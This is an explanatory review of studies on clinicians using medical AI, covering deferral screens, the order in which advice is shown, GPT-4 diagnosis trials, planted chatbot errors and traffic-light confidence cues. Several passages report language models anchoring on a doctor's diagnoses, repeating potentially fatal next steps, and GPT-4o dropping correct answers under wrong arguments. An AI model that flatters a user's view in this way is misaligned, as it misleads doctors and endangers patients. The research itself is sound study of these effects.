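Selective prediction uses a model's answer and a measure of confidence in it. The system shows the answer if the confidence is at or above a threshold, and otherwise defers. For a yes-or-no question, many models produce a score between 0 and 1, where 0.95 means "almost certainly yes" and 0.05 means "almost certainly no". Confidence is lowest in the middle, so the system might hide every score between 0.3 and 0.7. Widening that range hides more wrong answers but also more right ones.

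*Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* (2023) examined chest X-rays for a severe form of lung injury and found that doctors tended to be more accurate where the model was unsure. In its calculations, having the AI read every X-ray first and pass the uncertain ones to a doctor was more accurate than either alone. But this assumes that doctors read a deferred X-ray exactly as they would if there were no AI.

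The rule also assumes that the model's confidence is low when it is wrong. The rule would have failed with the pneumonia model in the 2023 experiment, which gave every patient over 80 a score high enough to pass any reasonable threshold. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on the confidence of medical AI models, concludes from earlier studies that models rarely abstain when abstaining matters clinically.

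The Michigan group avoided this problem in its second experiment by using the known answers to decide which predictions to hide. At least four doctors had reviewed each patient's full record to establish the true causes. The model made three predictions for each of the 45 patients, 135 in all. The software withheld 28 predictions, on which the model's average accuracy was 10%, and always showed clinicians the other 107, on which it was 91%. This design separates the effect of deferral on clinicians from whether a model can identify when to defer. However, it also selects predictions to withhold far more accurately than any system a hospital could expect to buy. Roughly 25 of the 28 hidden predictions were wrong, and software using a real confidence score would have to hide many more correct predictions to catch as many errors.

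### What clinicians did when the model deferred

The 259 participants worked in nine US states and had practised for a median of five years. Each judged three patients without AI and then six with it. Of the participants, 125 were chosen at random to see all of the AI's predictions as scores out of 100. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" whenever one of the 28 bad predictions would have come up. After judging the causes, participants chose treatments, which the researchers counted as correct if they matched the true causes.

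The table covers only the 28 affected predictions.

| | Without AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Diagnoses missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Withholding the model's wrong predictions brought clinicians' diagnostic accuracy back to within a point of its unaided level, and unneeded treatments back to about their unaided level. But clinicians missed needed treatments as often as when they saw the wrong predictions. Of every 100 treatments that patients needed, clinicians missed 31 without AI and 42 when the model withheld its prediction. This increase was statistically significant, but the rise in missed diagnoses was not. Diagnostic accuracy alone would therefore have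 overstated the benefit of withholding, which *OmniMed-Jev* describes as moving error from one place to another.

The unaided cases always came first, so part of the change may have come from clinicians tiring or hurrying through the later ones. That would explain why missed treatments rose by about the same amount in both groups. But missed treatments did not rise on the 107 predictions that were mostly right, which clinicians judged in the same later cases. The AI's help could have masked a decline in clinicians' performance on those predictions, and only a group that worked through all nine cases without AI could show whether it did.

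On those 107 predictions, clinicians' treatment decisions were 76% correct without AI, 81% when the software showed everything and 83% when it withheld bad predictions. Averaged over all 135 predictions, showing everything improved treatment decisions by about 1.5 percentage points and withholding by about four. Withholding was therefore probably the better design in this experiment, despite the missed treatments. However, this calculation counts a missed antibiotic and an unneeded one as equally bad, although missing one is worse for a patient with severe pneumonia.

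### Why "the model defers to you" is not neutral

The researchers had tried to make the message neutral. Before the AI cases began, everyone in the deferral group was asked whether a deferral meant that the AI predicted the condition was absent, predicted it was present, or might predict either and was giving no input. They could not continue until they chose the last answer, and they could reread the instructions at any time.

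The researchers offer three possible explanations for the missed diagnoses and treatments. One is that clinicians read a deferral as a "no", much as the students in the prescribing experiment relied on the absence of an alert. The screen made clear that the AI was giving no prediction, but clinicians may still have assumed that it would have flagged anything serious. That assumption was unfounded because about half of the 28 affected conditions were present, so a deferral gave almost no indication of whether a condition was present or absent.

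Another possible explanation is availability bias, the tendency to judge things as more likely when they come to mind easily. The AI made three predictions for each patient and usually withheld only one or two. Suppose it gives pneumonia a score of 85 and COPD a score of 10, but withholds its prediction for heart failure. The clinician sees a plausible cause, prescribes antibiotics, and may not consider whether the patient also needs a diuretic. If this explanation is right, the harm comes more from the predictions still shown than from the message that one was withheld.

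The third explanation is that a deferral makes a case seem harder, which shifts clinicians from intuitive to analytical thinking, and some research links analytical thinking to more diagnostic errors. Clinicians rated the deferred cases slightly harder than cases they judged unaided (1.27 against 1.17 on a four-point scale). But a shift to analytical thinking does not explain why they missed more treatments without also giving more unneeded ones.

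The experiment cannot separate these explanations, which need different remedies. If clinicians misread the message, better wording or training might fix the problem. If the visible predictions draw attention away from the hidden one, the screen has to change, for example by requiring clinicians to make an entry for the deferred condition before it shows the other predictions.

Experience with such software may teach clinicians what a deferral means, which hints that training might help. Among the 78 clinicians who had used it in their practice, the share of needed treatments they missed barely changed, from 35% without AI to 37% when the model deferred. Among the 181 who had not, it rose from 30% to 43%. But the researchers did not assign anyone to have experience, and the experienced group was also older, more often male and more likely to be doctors than nurse practitioners or physician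 assistants. Profession probably does not explain the difference, because missed treatments rose by about ten points among both doctors and the others. Age or interest in technology could explain it. It may also be due to chance, because so few participants had experience, and the researchers did not test it for significance.

### Hiding everything or only part

An earlier experiment found that deferral messages made people more accurate. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 online participants whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. A model had deferred on all 80 photographs, and its predictions were wrong for about half of them. For each photograph, participants saw the model's prediction, a message that it had deferred, both or neither.

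People were most accurate when they saw only the message, at 61.9%, compared with 58.4% when they saw nothing from the AI. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people took the message as a sign that the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder. Seeing the prediction reduced accuracy, even when the message accompanied it. On photographs the model had got wrong, people were right 41.9% of the time when they saw only the prediction and about half the time in the other conditions.

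The Michigan clinicians also seem to have taken a deferral as a sign of difficulty, but it did not help them. The researchers point to a difference in design. The Serengeti task had one question, and the AI's answer was either shown or hidden, whereas in the hospital task some answers stayed on the screen when others were withheld. This fits the availability hypothesis, but the experiments also differ in almost everything else, including the participants, the stakes and the amount of evidence to consider. Bondi and colleagues doubted that their result would carry over to other settings.

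A hospital could copy the Serengeti design by hiding all three of a patient's predictions whenever the model has low confidence in one, rather than leaving a gap where that one would be. For the 23 patients with a bad prediction, this would hide 41 mostly correct predictions along with 28 mostly wrong ones. Nobody appears to have tested whether clinicians would do better this way.

Other designs keep every prediction visible and show how reliable it is, for instance with colour-coded cues. The University of California, San Francisco has registered a trial in which clinicians judge eight cases of chest pain or breathlessness. They estimate the probability of five diagnoses from the patient's history, then see accurate or misleading AI output, with or without a range of uncertainty, and estimate again.

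## Diagnosis with a language model: before or after the doctor's own answer

Asking clinicians for an estimate before they see the AI's output, as the San Francisco trial does, should limit anchoring, the pull of a first answer that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. Suppose a patient has chest pain and the AI suggests acid reflux. A doctor who reads this first may ask about meals and heartburn before asking whether the pain comes on with exercise. Many people have occasional heartburn, so the answers will seem to support reflux. The suggestion then affects both which evidence the doctor collects and how they weigh it. But doctors also anchor on their own first idea, so delaying the AI's answer does not remove the problem.

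### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing interrupts quick, intuitive judgement, and doctors used it long before AI. Their methods included checklists, a pause before settling on a diagnosis, and a requirement to explicitly rule out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to the design of AI advice. They cite evidence that forcing improves diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias does.

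In their experiment, 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three times out of four. In two simple designs, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. The three forcing designs showed them only on request, after the participant had answered, or after a 30-second wait.

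| Choosing which ingredient to remove | Correct, all meals | Correct when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | |
| Simple designs | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people using them still did far worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that forcing made people somewhat less accurate when the AI was right (roughly 67% with forcing and 72% without). The three designs did not differ detectably, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first over a simple delay.

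Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. The average difference in liking was small (3.62 against 3.78 out of 5) and could be due to chance. Still, if a hospital chooses the screen its staff prefer, they may miss more of the AI's errors.

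### Radiologists who answered first

Experts doing their own job may respond differently from online volunteers choosing ingredients. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested 19 veterinary radiologists who worked for the pet healthcare company Mars. Each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's results together with the image, and eight recorded a provisional answer before seeing them.

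The AI displayed a red triangle beside any finding it rated at 60% confidence or higher. Findings just above and just below that threshold should be about equally likely to be present, so a large jump there in how often radiologists marked findings as present suggests that they were responding to the triangle. Radiologists who saw the AI from the start marked 20% of findings just below the threshold as present and 48% of those just above it. Those who answered before seeing the AI marked 25% and 40%. They rarely changed their answers afterward, so most of their 15-point jump probably reflects real differences between the findings. The additional 13 points in the other group look like anchoring. In a later analysis, the effect nearly disappeared for findings that needed urgent care.

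Answering first weakened the anchoring, but it also led radiologists to disregard the AI. They revised only 70 of 10,560 findings, or about 5% of the findings on which they and the AI disagreed. They found the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% among radiologists who saw its output from the start. Both groups took about 190 seconds per image, so the extra step added no noticeable time. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists revised so few findings because reopening a finished analysis takes effort. *The Devil's Advocate*, which describes an experiment with 30 experienced rehabilitation doctors, argues that late advice also makes contradictions more obvious and can threaten a senior expert's professional identity.

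Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. On the findings with the clearest right answers, when the AI was right, radiologists who saw its output from the start were 96% accurate and those who answered first were 94% accurate. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. If those differences were exact, answering first would give higher accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time. Across all findings, it was wrong about 6% of the time. With 19 radiologists, differences this small could easily be due to chance, and the calculation treats a missed tumour and a harmless false alarm as equally bad.

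### The trial with a customised GPT-4

A language model can answer an open question, such as what is wrong with a patient and what to do next, which gives the doctor more to accept or reject than a flag on an image does. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. Half had only their usual reference sources, and the other half could also use GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, the proposed reasons why GPT-4 didn't help the doctors more include poor prompting, anchoring on their own first list of diagnoses and dismissing correct suggestions, but the trial tested none of these.

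Some of the same researchers then tried to improve the collaboration without retraining the model. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, who worked on the same cases as in the earlier trial. The researchers gave GPT-4 detailed instructions to analyse each case independently, then compare its analysis with the doctor's. The model produced a table listing each diagnosis, who had proposed it, and the evidence for and against it. The doctor could then discuss the case with the AI.

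In the AI-first group, doctors pasted the case into the software and saw its analysis before writing their own. In the AI-second group, doctors first wrote their answers using ordinary resources such as PubMed and Google, then pasted the case and those answers into the software, and then kept or revised them. Every doctor had to give three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis, and up to three next steps. Graders scored each answer out of 19 without knowing which group it came from.

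| | AI first | AI second |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 27 | 43 |
| Completed cases | 108 | 146 |
| Average score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |
| Doctors who did not discuss any case with the AI | 11% | 33% |

The AI-second doctors averaged 75% on their first answers, which they gave using ordinary resources alone. Their average rose seven points after they saw the AI, but some of that gain may have come simply from looking at the case again, because no group reconsidered its answers without AI. A second look can't explain the AI-first doctors' ten-point advantage over the 75% score, since they answered only once. The AI alone averaged 87%, and neither group did better than that.

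The difference of three percentage points between the two orders was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The researchers sized the trial to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. AI-first doctors scored 8.9 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that most directly affect a patient's care. Those parts are worth four of each case's 19 points, so the gap is about a third of a point.

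That result is a reason to run another trial, but it is too weak to settle which order is better. It was one of several secondary comparisons, and the statistical test treated cases as independent even though each doctor completed several. The groups also differed in more than order. The comparison table appeared automatically for AI-second doctors but was optional for the others, and the software failed to produce it in 10% of AI-second cases.

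Doctors in the AI-second group answered before and after seeing the AI's advice, so the researchers could compare the two answers. Scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases (36%) and fell in 12 (8%), nearly always by one point. The advice may have misled AI-first doctors just as often, but they had no earlier answers to compare. Recording doctors' first answers would therefore help a hospital measure how often its software makes their answers worse, even if doing so does not improve their decisions.

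### When the AI has read the doctor's answer

The software was supposed to give AI-second doctors an independent opinion. It was instructed to complete its own analysis before considering the doctor's, but the text it received already included the doctor's answers. A language model generates its reply from all the text it receives, so an instruction to ignore part of it may not work.

To check whether the AI's lists were really independent, Everett and colleagues sampled 29 cases from each group and compared the lists with diagnoses written by AI-second doctors. The AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the AI-second cases. This happened in only 3% of the AI-first cases, where the AI had never seen those diagnoses and any match was a coincidence. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The sample covered only two of the six patient cases, but the difference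 for diagnoses is too large to attribute to chance.

The AI had anchored on the doctor, the reverse of the usual concern. If the AI has copied the doctor's three diagnoses, its agreement is weak evidence that they are right, though it will naturally make the doctor more confident. In an invented example, a doctor's list omits the correct diagnosis in 20 of 100 cases. An AI that works alone includes the correct diagnosis 90% of the time, whether or not the doctor listed it, so it would supply the missing diagnosis in 18 of the 20. If the AI reads the doctor's list and repeats it half the time, it would supply the diagnosis in only nine. In ten of the other 11 cases, the doctor would see an apparently independent opinion confirm an incomplete list.

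This example probably exaggerates the harm in the trial, where the AI gave five diagnoses and could repeat the doctor's three and still add the right one. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a doctor's list in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 published cases and 21 versions of eight language models. When the list lacked the correct diagnosis, the models included that diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average than when they worked alone. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. When the list contained the correct diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 points more often, though part of that gain came from repeating the list.

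The researchers also reran the cases from the Everett trial with GPT-4o. The model's list contained at least three of the doctor's diagnoses in 8.3% of runs when it had not read them, and in 79.4% when it had. Doctors had also rated some of the planned next steps as potentially fatal, and GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of these in at least one of its 20 runs.

### Keeping the two opinions separate

In the Everett trial, whichever answered second, the doctor or the AI, had already seen the other's answer, so only the first answer was independent. Software could keep both answers independent. When the doctor opened the case, it would send the record to the model and store the reply without showing it. The screen would show the two answers side by side only after the doctor had entered a diagnosis and plan. The software would then send both answers to the model in a separate request to produce the table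 of disagreements and critiques. To save time, it could interrupt the doctor only when the answers differed in an important way, as PRAIM's warning appeared only after a radiologist had called suspicious images normal.

Compared with the AI-second order, this arrangement needs one more request to the model and no more work from the doctor. But hiding the doctor's final answer from the model does not guarantee that the model's answer is independent. In the trial, everyone pasted in the same prepared case. A doctor who types their own summary may leave out facts that don't fit their diagnosis, and a hospital record often contains earlier doctors' working diagnoses. The software would have to give the model the test results and the patient's history without those opinions, which may be hard to separate in written notes.

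Discussion between the doctor and the AI can also undo the separation between their answers. In a study by Lopez and colleagues, simulated doctors argued for a plausible but wrong diagnosis after a model had chosen the right one. GPT-4o abandoned its correct answer in 97.0% of runs. Versions of GPT-5 that reasoned before replying abandoned theirs in only about 6% or 7%, but when their first answer was wrong, a correct argument changed it to the right one only about 27% of the time. The screen should therefore keep the AI's original answer visible after the conversation starts, so that the doctor can see whether it has changed.

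If the software cannot separate the opinions, telling the model that the doctor is unsure may help. When the researchers added a sentence to the doctor's reasoning that expressed low confidence, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash recovered the accuracy they had lost to misleading lists. The added sentence did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous suggestions.

Separation would also leave the problem that Fogliato and colleagues found, that people who have committed to an answer may disregard the AI. The Everett trial is somewhat encouraging, because the fourteen AI-second doctors who never discussed a case with the AI all changed something after reading its analysis. The table may have helped by showing specific disagreements. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, watched 12 clinicians work through written cases and found that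 in ordinary chat they often scanned the reply for one confirming detail and moved on. Visual layouts of the AI's reasoning led them to engage more critically. They disliked layered screens, however, which could be a problem for designs that rely on progressive disclosure.

### What the scores leave out about over-reliance

A doctor in the Everett trial who copied the AI's answers without reading the cases would have scored about 87%, more than the average in either group. Higher scores could therefore mean that the design helped doctors think, or that it led more of them to copy the AI. The AI was usually right and the researchers planted no errors, so the trial has few cases that could distinguish these explanations. The 12 cases in which scores fell are not enough to calculate an over-reliance rate, which also requires the number of cases in which the AI's advice was wrong.

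*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared 46 physicians' answers to questions alone and with a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model. When a doctor had been wrong and the model was right, the doctor adopted its answer 64.3% of the time. When the doctor had been right and the model was wrong, the doctor followed its advice 35.4% of the time.

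Both rates differed greatly depending on whether the advice came with a supporting citation. Doctors adopted 77% of correct advice with a citation and 34% without one. They resisted wrong advice 35% of the time when it had a citation and 92% of the time when it did not. Doctors may have treated the presence of a citation as proof instead of using it to check the advice. Cited and uncited answers may also have differed in other ways, such as in plausibility. Researchers can control for this in trials by planting errors in chatbot advice.

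### Timing and presentation in the wider research

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI. Only one had tested the order of advice, and its clinicians performed better when they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own assessment. The review covered research up to May 2025 and excluded studies with fewer than 30 participants, so it left out the Everett trial and the veterinary experiment. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) also found that doctors who used AI while reasoning did as well as those who consulted it afterwards, and sometimes better.

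If an AI is more accurate than the doctors using it, any design that makes them follow it more often will tend to raise their scores, so these results do not show that early advice improves a doctor's judgement. The same design could lower scores in a hospital where the AI performs worse, or for a group of patients on whom it often fails. Researchers would need to compare the two orders separately for cases where the AI's advice is right and cases where it is wrong.

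The review's evidence on presentation is broader but inconsistent. Of 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm. Two studies examined the effect of showing how certain the software is. In one, this improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI indicated high certainty, possibly because they stopped checking. In another study, clinicians agreed with the AI more often when its advice was worded as an instruction than when it was a neutral description of the situation. Jackson and colleagues found only three studies that used large language models and only two that took place in real clinical care.

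## Planted errors in chatbot advice: training and traffic-light warnings

Two randomised trials from Lahore, Pakistan, tested how doctors respond to errors planted in a chatbot's recommendations. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues ran one of them in mid-2025 and published it in the journal NEJM AI in 2026. It tested how much wrong advice harms the answers of doctors who had training in AI. The other trial, which they released in June 2026, tested a warning displayed beside the advice.

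### Wrong advice for trained doctors

All 44 physicians in the 2025 trial had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using ordinary reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations for 22 physicians, chosen at random, and none in those for the other 22. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups opened the recommendations.

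The trial's registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), describes scoring much like the Everett trial's, with points for evidence and next steps as well as diagnoses. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group they came from. The team's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reports these results.

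| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, but only three had wrong advice. If the physicians did equally well on the other three, their scores on the flawed cases fell by about 28 points. The drop was probably larger among those who opened the recommendations, since physicians who didn't read the wrong advice couldn't be misled by it.

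The trial had no group without AI, so the 28 points combine the effect of seeing an error with the effect of missing the correct advice that the other group received. US doctors in the Everett trial scored 75% using ordinary resources alone. If the Lahore physicians would also have scored 75% without AI, about ten of the 28 points came from missing the correct advice and 18 from the error. The cases and doctors differed between the trials, so this split is only illustrative, but a hospital deciding whether to introduce a chatbot needs to know how much the errors alone lower scores.

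### Would a colleague's mistake have done the same?

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) raised the more basic objection that wrong information misleads people whatever its source, so the result need not show a bias specific to machines. The Lahore trial compared good information with bad and found that good information led to better answers. Doctors who read a referral letter with the wrong diagnosis will also tend to do worse than those who read a correct letter, but this wouldn't show that they have a bias specific to letters.

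The drop in scores doesn't prove that the physicians trusted the chatbot too much. A doctor who gives considerable weight to a source that is right nine times out of ten will do better overall but worse when the source is wrong, and a trial that plants errors mainly measures performance in those cases. The Lahore physicians received wrong advice in half of their cases, probably far more often than they had reason to expect. To show excessive trust, the researchers would need evidence that the physicians could have recognised the errors with a reasonable check, or that they followed the chatbot more readily than its accuracy justified.

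The prescribing experiment with Australian students is stronger on this point because it found that they were less likely to look up a dangerous medicine when they believed software was checking for them. But it didn't compare software with a human adviser either, so they might also have checked less if they had believed a pharmacist was reviewing their orders.

To separate the two explanations, a study would need a comparison group that reads the same recommendations, errors included, but believes they come from a colleague. Both groups would need the same information about how often the adviser is right. If physicians followed the errors equally often in both groups, the Lahore result would reflect a general tendency to trust advice, whereas if they followed the chatbot more often, the difference would reflect a bias towards machines. A third group with no advice would show how much harm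 the errors did in either case.

Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, used part of this design with 372 Danish primary care physicians. The physicians made decisions about written cases of urinary tract infection before and after receiving a diagnostic signal. The researchers compared AI signals with equally accurate signals from established decision-support tools. This isolates the effect of calling a signal AI, but the study did not include a comparison with advice from a person.

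Whether a doctor would have believed a colleague too affects which remedy is likely to work for the hospital, though it makes no difference to the patient. Teaching doctors about the particular weaknesses of chatbots makes most sense if they trust chatbots more than other sources. If they are using chatbot advice because it is usually good, they need help identifying the bad advice.

*Human-AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models* summarises an article in which Rodman and Zwaan, two of the reply's signatories, say researchers should ask whether a clinician working with AI performs better than human reasoning alone. On this view, biases in a model do not automatically make it defective, and removing them may not improve care. The 2025 trial can't answer their question because nobody in it worked without AI.

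### What training has achieved

The trial shows that a 20-hour course was not enough to prevent the harm from wrong advice. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether it reduced that harm. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or more. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, another randomised trial, enrolled 60 physicians, all of whom also had AI training. Estimating the value of a course requires randomly assigning some doctors to take it and others to wait, then giving both groups the same mixture of right and wrong advice.

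*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) reports that there is also little research on automation bias among students early in medical school. It describes a pilot that combined a lecture on AI's capabilities and limits with a chatbot exercise.

Knowing the medical subject may protect doctors from wrong AI advice more than knowing about AI does. In *The importance of clinical experience in AI-assisted corneal diagnosis*, ophthalmologists diagnosed diseases of the cornea, the clear front of the eye, before and after seeing AI diagnoses. The researchers had deliberately made 30% of the AI diagnoses wrong. In those cases, seeing the AI's answer cut the accuracy of doctors who did not specialise in the cornea from 54.5% to 31.6%. Corneal specialists' accuracy fell from 60.3% to 53.2%, a drop that could be due to chance. The study recorded each doctor's unaided answers, which the Lahore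 trial did not, so the loss is not just the absence of good advice.

The ophthalmologists' overall accuracy barely changed (75.2% before the AI and 75.9% after) because gains on the other cases offset the losses. A hospital that looked only at the overall figure would conclude that the AI had no effect. The results also raise a practical problem, because the doctors who could gain the most from an AI's advice are often working outside their specialty, where they are least able to check it.

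### How the traffic light works

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether information on the screen could help where training had not been enough. Seventy-two physicians with AI training each judged six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. All had access to the same recommendations, but one of the two groups also saw two cues, which the researchers call a behavioural nudge.

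The first cue, at the top of the panel, gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions to remind physicians that it makes mistakes. Below it, each recommendation came with a percentage and a red, orange or green light. The colours rated the reliability of the advice, whereas the Kenyan system AI Consult uses similar colours to grade how serious a problem is.

According to the trial's registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software uses the average to choose a colour. GPT-5.1 is also the model whose advice the system is checking. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only if it is 100%. Even a green light comes with a standard safety warning.

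These invented ratings show the rule at work for a chatbot with a benchmark accuracy of 85%.

| Confidence ratings from the three models | Average | Light |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 75%, 70% | 68% | Red |
| 95%, 90%, 88% | 91% | Orange |
| 100%, 100%, 60% | 87% | Orange |
| 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% | Green |

The third row shows a weakness of averaging. One model's confidence rating is low, but the physician sees the same colour as in the second row, where all three ratings are fairly high. Showing the lowest rating, or a note that the ratings differ widely, would preserve this difference. The rule also makes green very rare unless models often give ratings of 100%, so the light may mostly distinguish red from orange.

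The benchmark sets the threshold, so a chatbot with a better benchmark score needs higher ratings to avoid a red light. This is reasonable if red means "less certain than usual for this chatbot", but a physician could easily read it as "probably wrong".

### What the 7.6-point gain means

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The true benefit could be very small or quite large. If the whole 7.6-point difference came from the three cases with planted errors, the average gain on those cases was about 15 points.

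This result can't be combined with the 14-point loss in the earlier trial to show that the cues repair half of the damage, because the trials used different versions of ChatGPT and different comparison groups. The comparison group in the 2025 trial had error-free advice, whereas both groups in the traffic-light trial had flawed advice, so the traffic-light trial didn't measure how much damage the errors did or how much of it remained.

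The trial also tested the two cues only together. The accuracy statement might have made physicians more sceptical of everything the chatbot wrote, which would help on the flawed cases but could lead them to reject good advice on the others. The light could have focused their scepticism on the flawed cases, which would be much more useful. A trial with four groups (neither cue, the statement alone, the light alone, and both) could separate these effects. It would need far more than 72 physicians, since even the combined effect was only just distinguishable from a very small one. It should also report scores for right and wrong advice separately.

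Qazi and colleagues suggest that their approach could preserve clinical judgement. The higher scores are compatible with that, but physicians could also have scored higher by obeying the red light, itself the output of an AI system, without thinking any harder about the patient. They would then be relying on three models instead of one. That may still be an improvement if the three are more accurate together, but it would leave physicians no better protected when the light is wrong. Recording how long physicians spent on each case and which references they opened, as the prescribing experiment did, would help to show whether the light prompted them to check the advice.

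Unlike the Michigan group's approach of withholding doubtful outputs, traffic-light warnings leave the advice visible, so a correct recommendation with a red light can still help.

### When the rating models share the error

The traffic-light warnings depend on GPT-5.1's ratings, and planted errors probably make those ratings look more accurate than they would be on real errors. The researchers altered recommendations to make them wrong, so GPT-5.1 was often rating something it would not have written itself. If GPT-5.1 recommends the wrong test because of a mistake about the disease, the same mistake will probably lead it to rate its own recommendation highly.

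Using models from other companies helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose a chatbot gives wrong advice in 100 of 1,000 cases, and each of three rating models misses 30% of those errors. If the models' misses are independent, all three will miss about three of the 100 errors (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 100 = 2.7). If they always miss the same errors, all three will miss 30, and the second and third models add nothing. Models trained on much of the same text should fall between these extremes.

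Eyewire's *International Study Shows Large Language Models Now Excel on Ophthalmology Specialty Exams* reports several exam questions on which every model in the study gave the same wrong answer. In one, the models gave a common drug treatment as the answer instead of a brain scan that the patient needed. A traffic light based on those models might well have shown orange or green. A physician who doubted the drug would then have seen apparent confirmation from three sources, which could be worse than seeing no light.

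Confidence ratings can also fail without any agreement between models. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) measured how well a model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones on specialist-level medical questions. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is equivalent to a coin toss. The model scored 0.506, and five methods of correcting its confidence failed because rescaling a number can't add information. The paper recommends using signals from outside the model, such as a separate estimate of how difficult the question is. The Lahore ratings could be better, since judging a finished recommendation may be easier than judging one's own answer to a ten-option question. But they probably get worse in the specialties where a general doctor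 most needs them.

*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports more favourable results, with one important exception. The model it tested was mostly too cautious. In most conditions it was right every time, but its average confidence was only between 75% and 85%. When a patient had features of both moderate Alzheimer-type disease and depression, however, it was right in only four of nine trials and its confidence was still 72.8%. No single benchmark for the traffic-light rule would handle both situations well. At 85%, many of the correct answers would get a red light. At 70%, the ambiguous cases would on average get orange, the same colour as the correct ones.

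### Doctors who saw the outcomes

Clinicians might not need a warning light if they could learn from experience which outputs to distrust. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians. The physicians treated 60 imaginary patients for a fictitious illness, Lyndsay syndrome, with a drug of unproven effectiveness. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

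The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well in both groups. It helped in one experiment and had no effect in the other. Afterwards, physicians rated its effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Drug that helped (105 physicians) | Useless drug (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with and without the drug | 70% and 20% | 70% and 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients given the drug | 89.3% | 78.3% |
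| "Low sensitivity" patients given the drug | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Rated effectiveness, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

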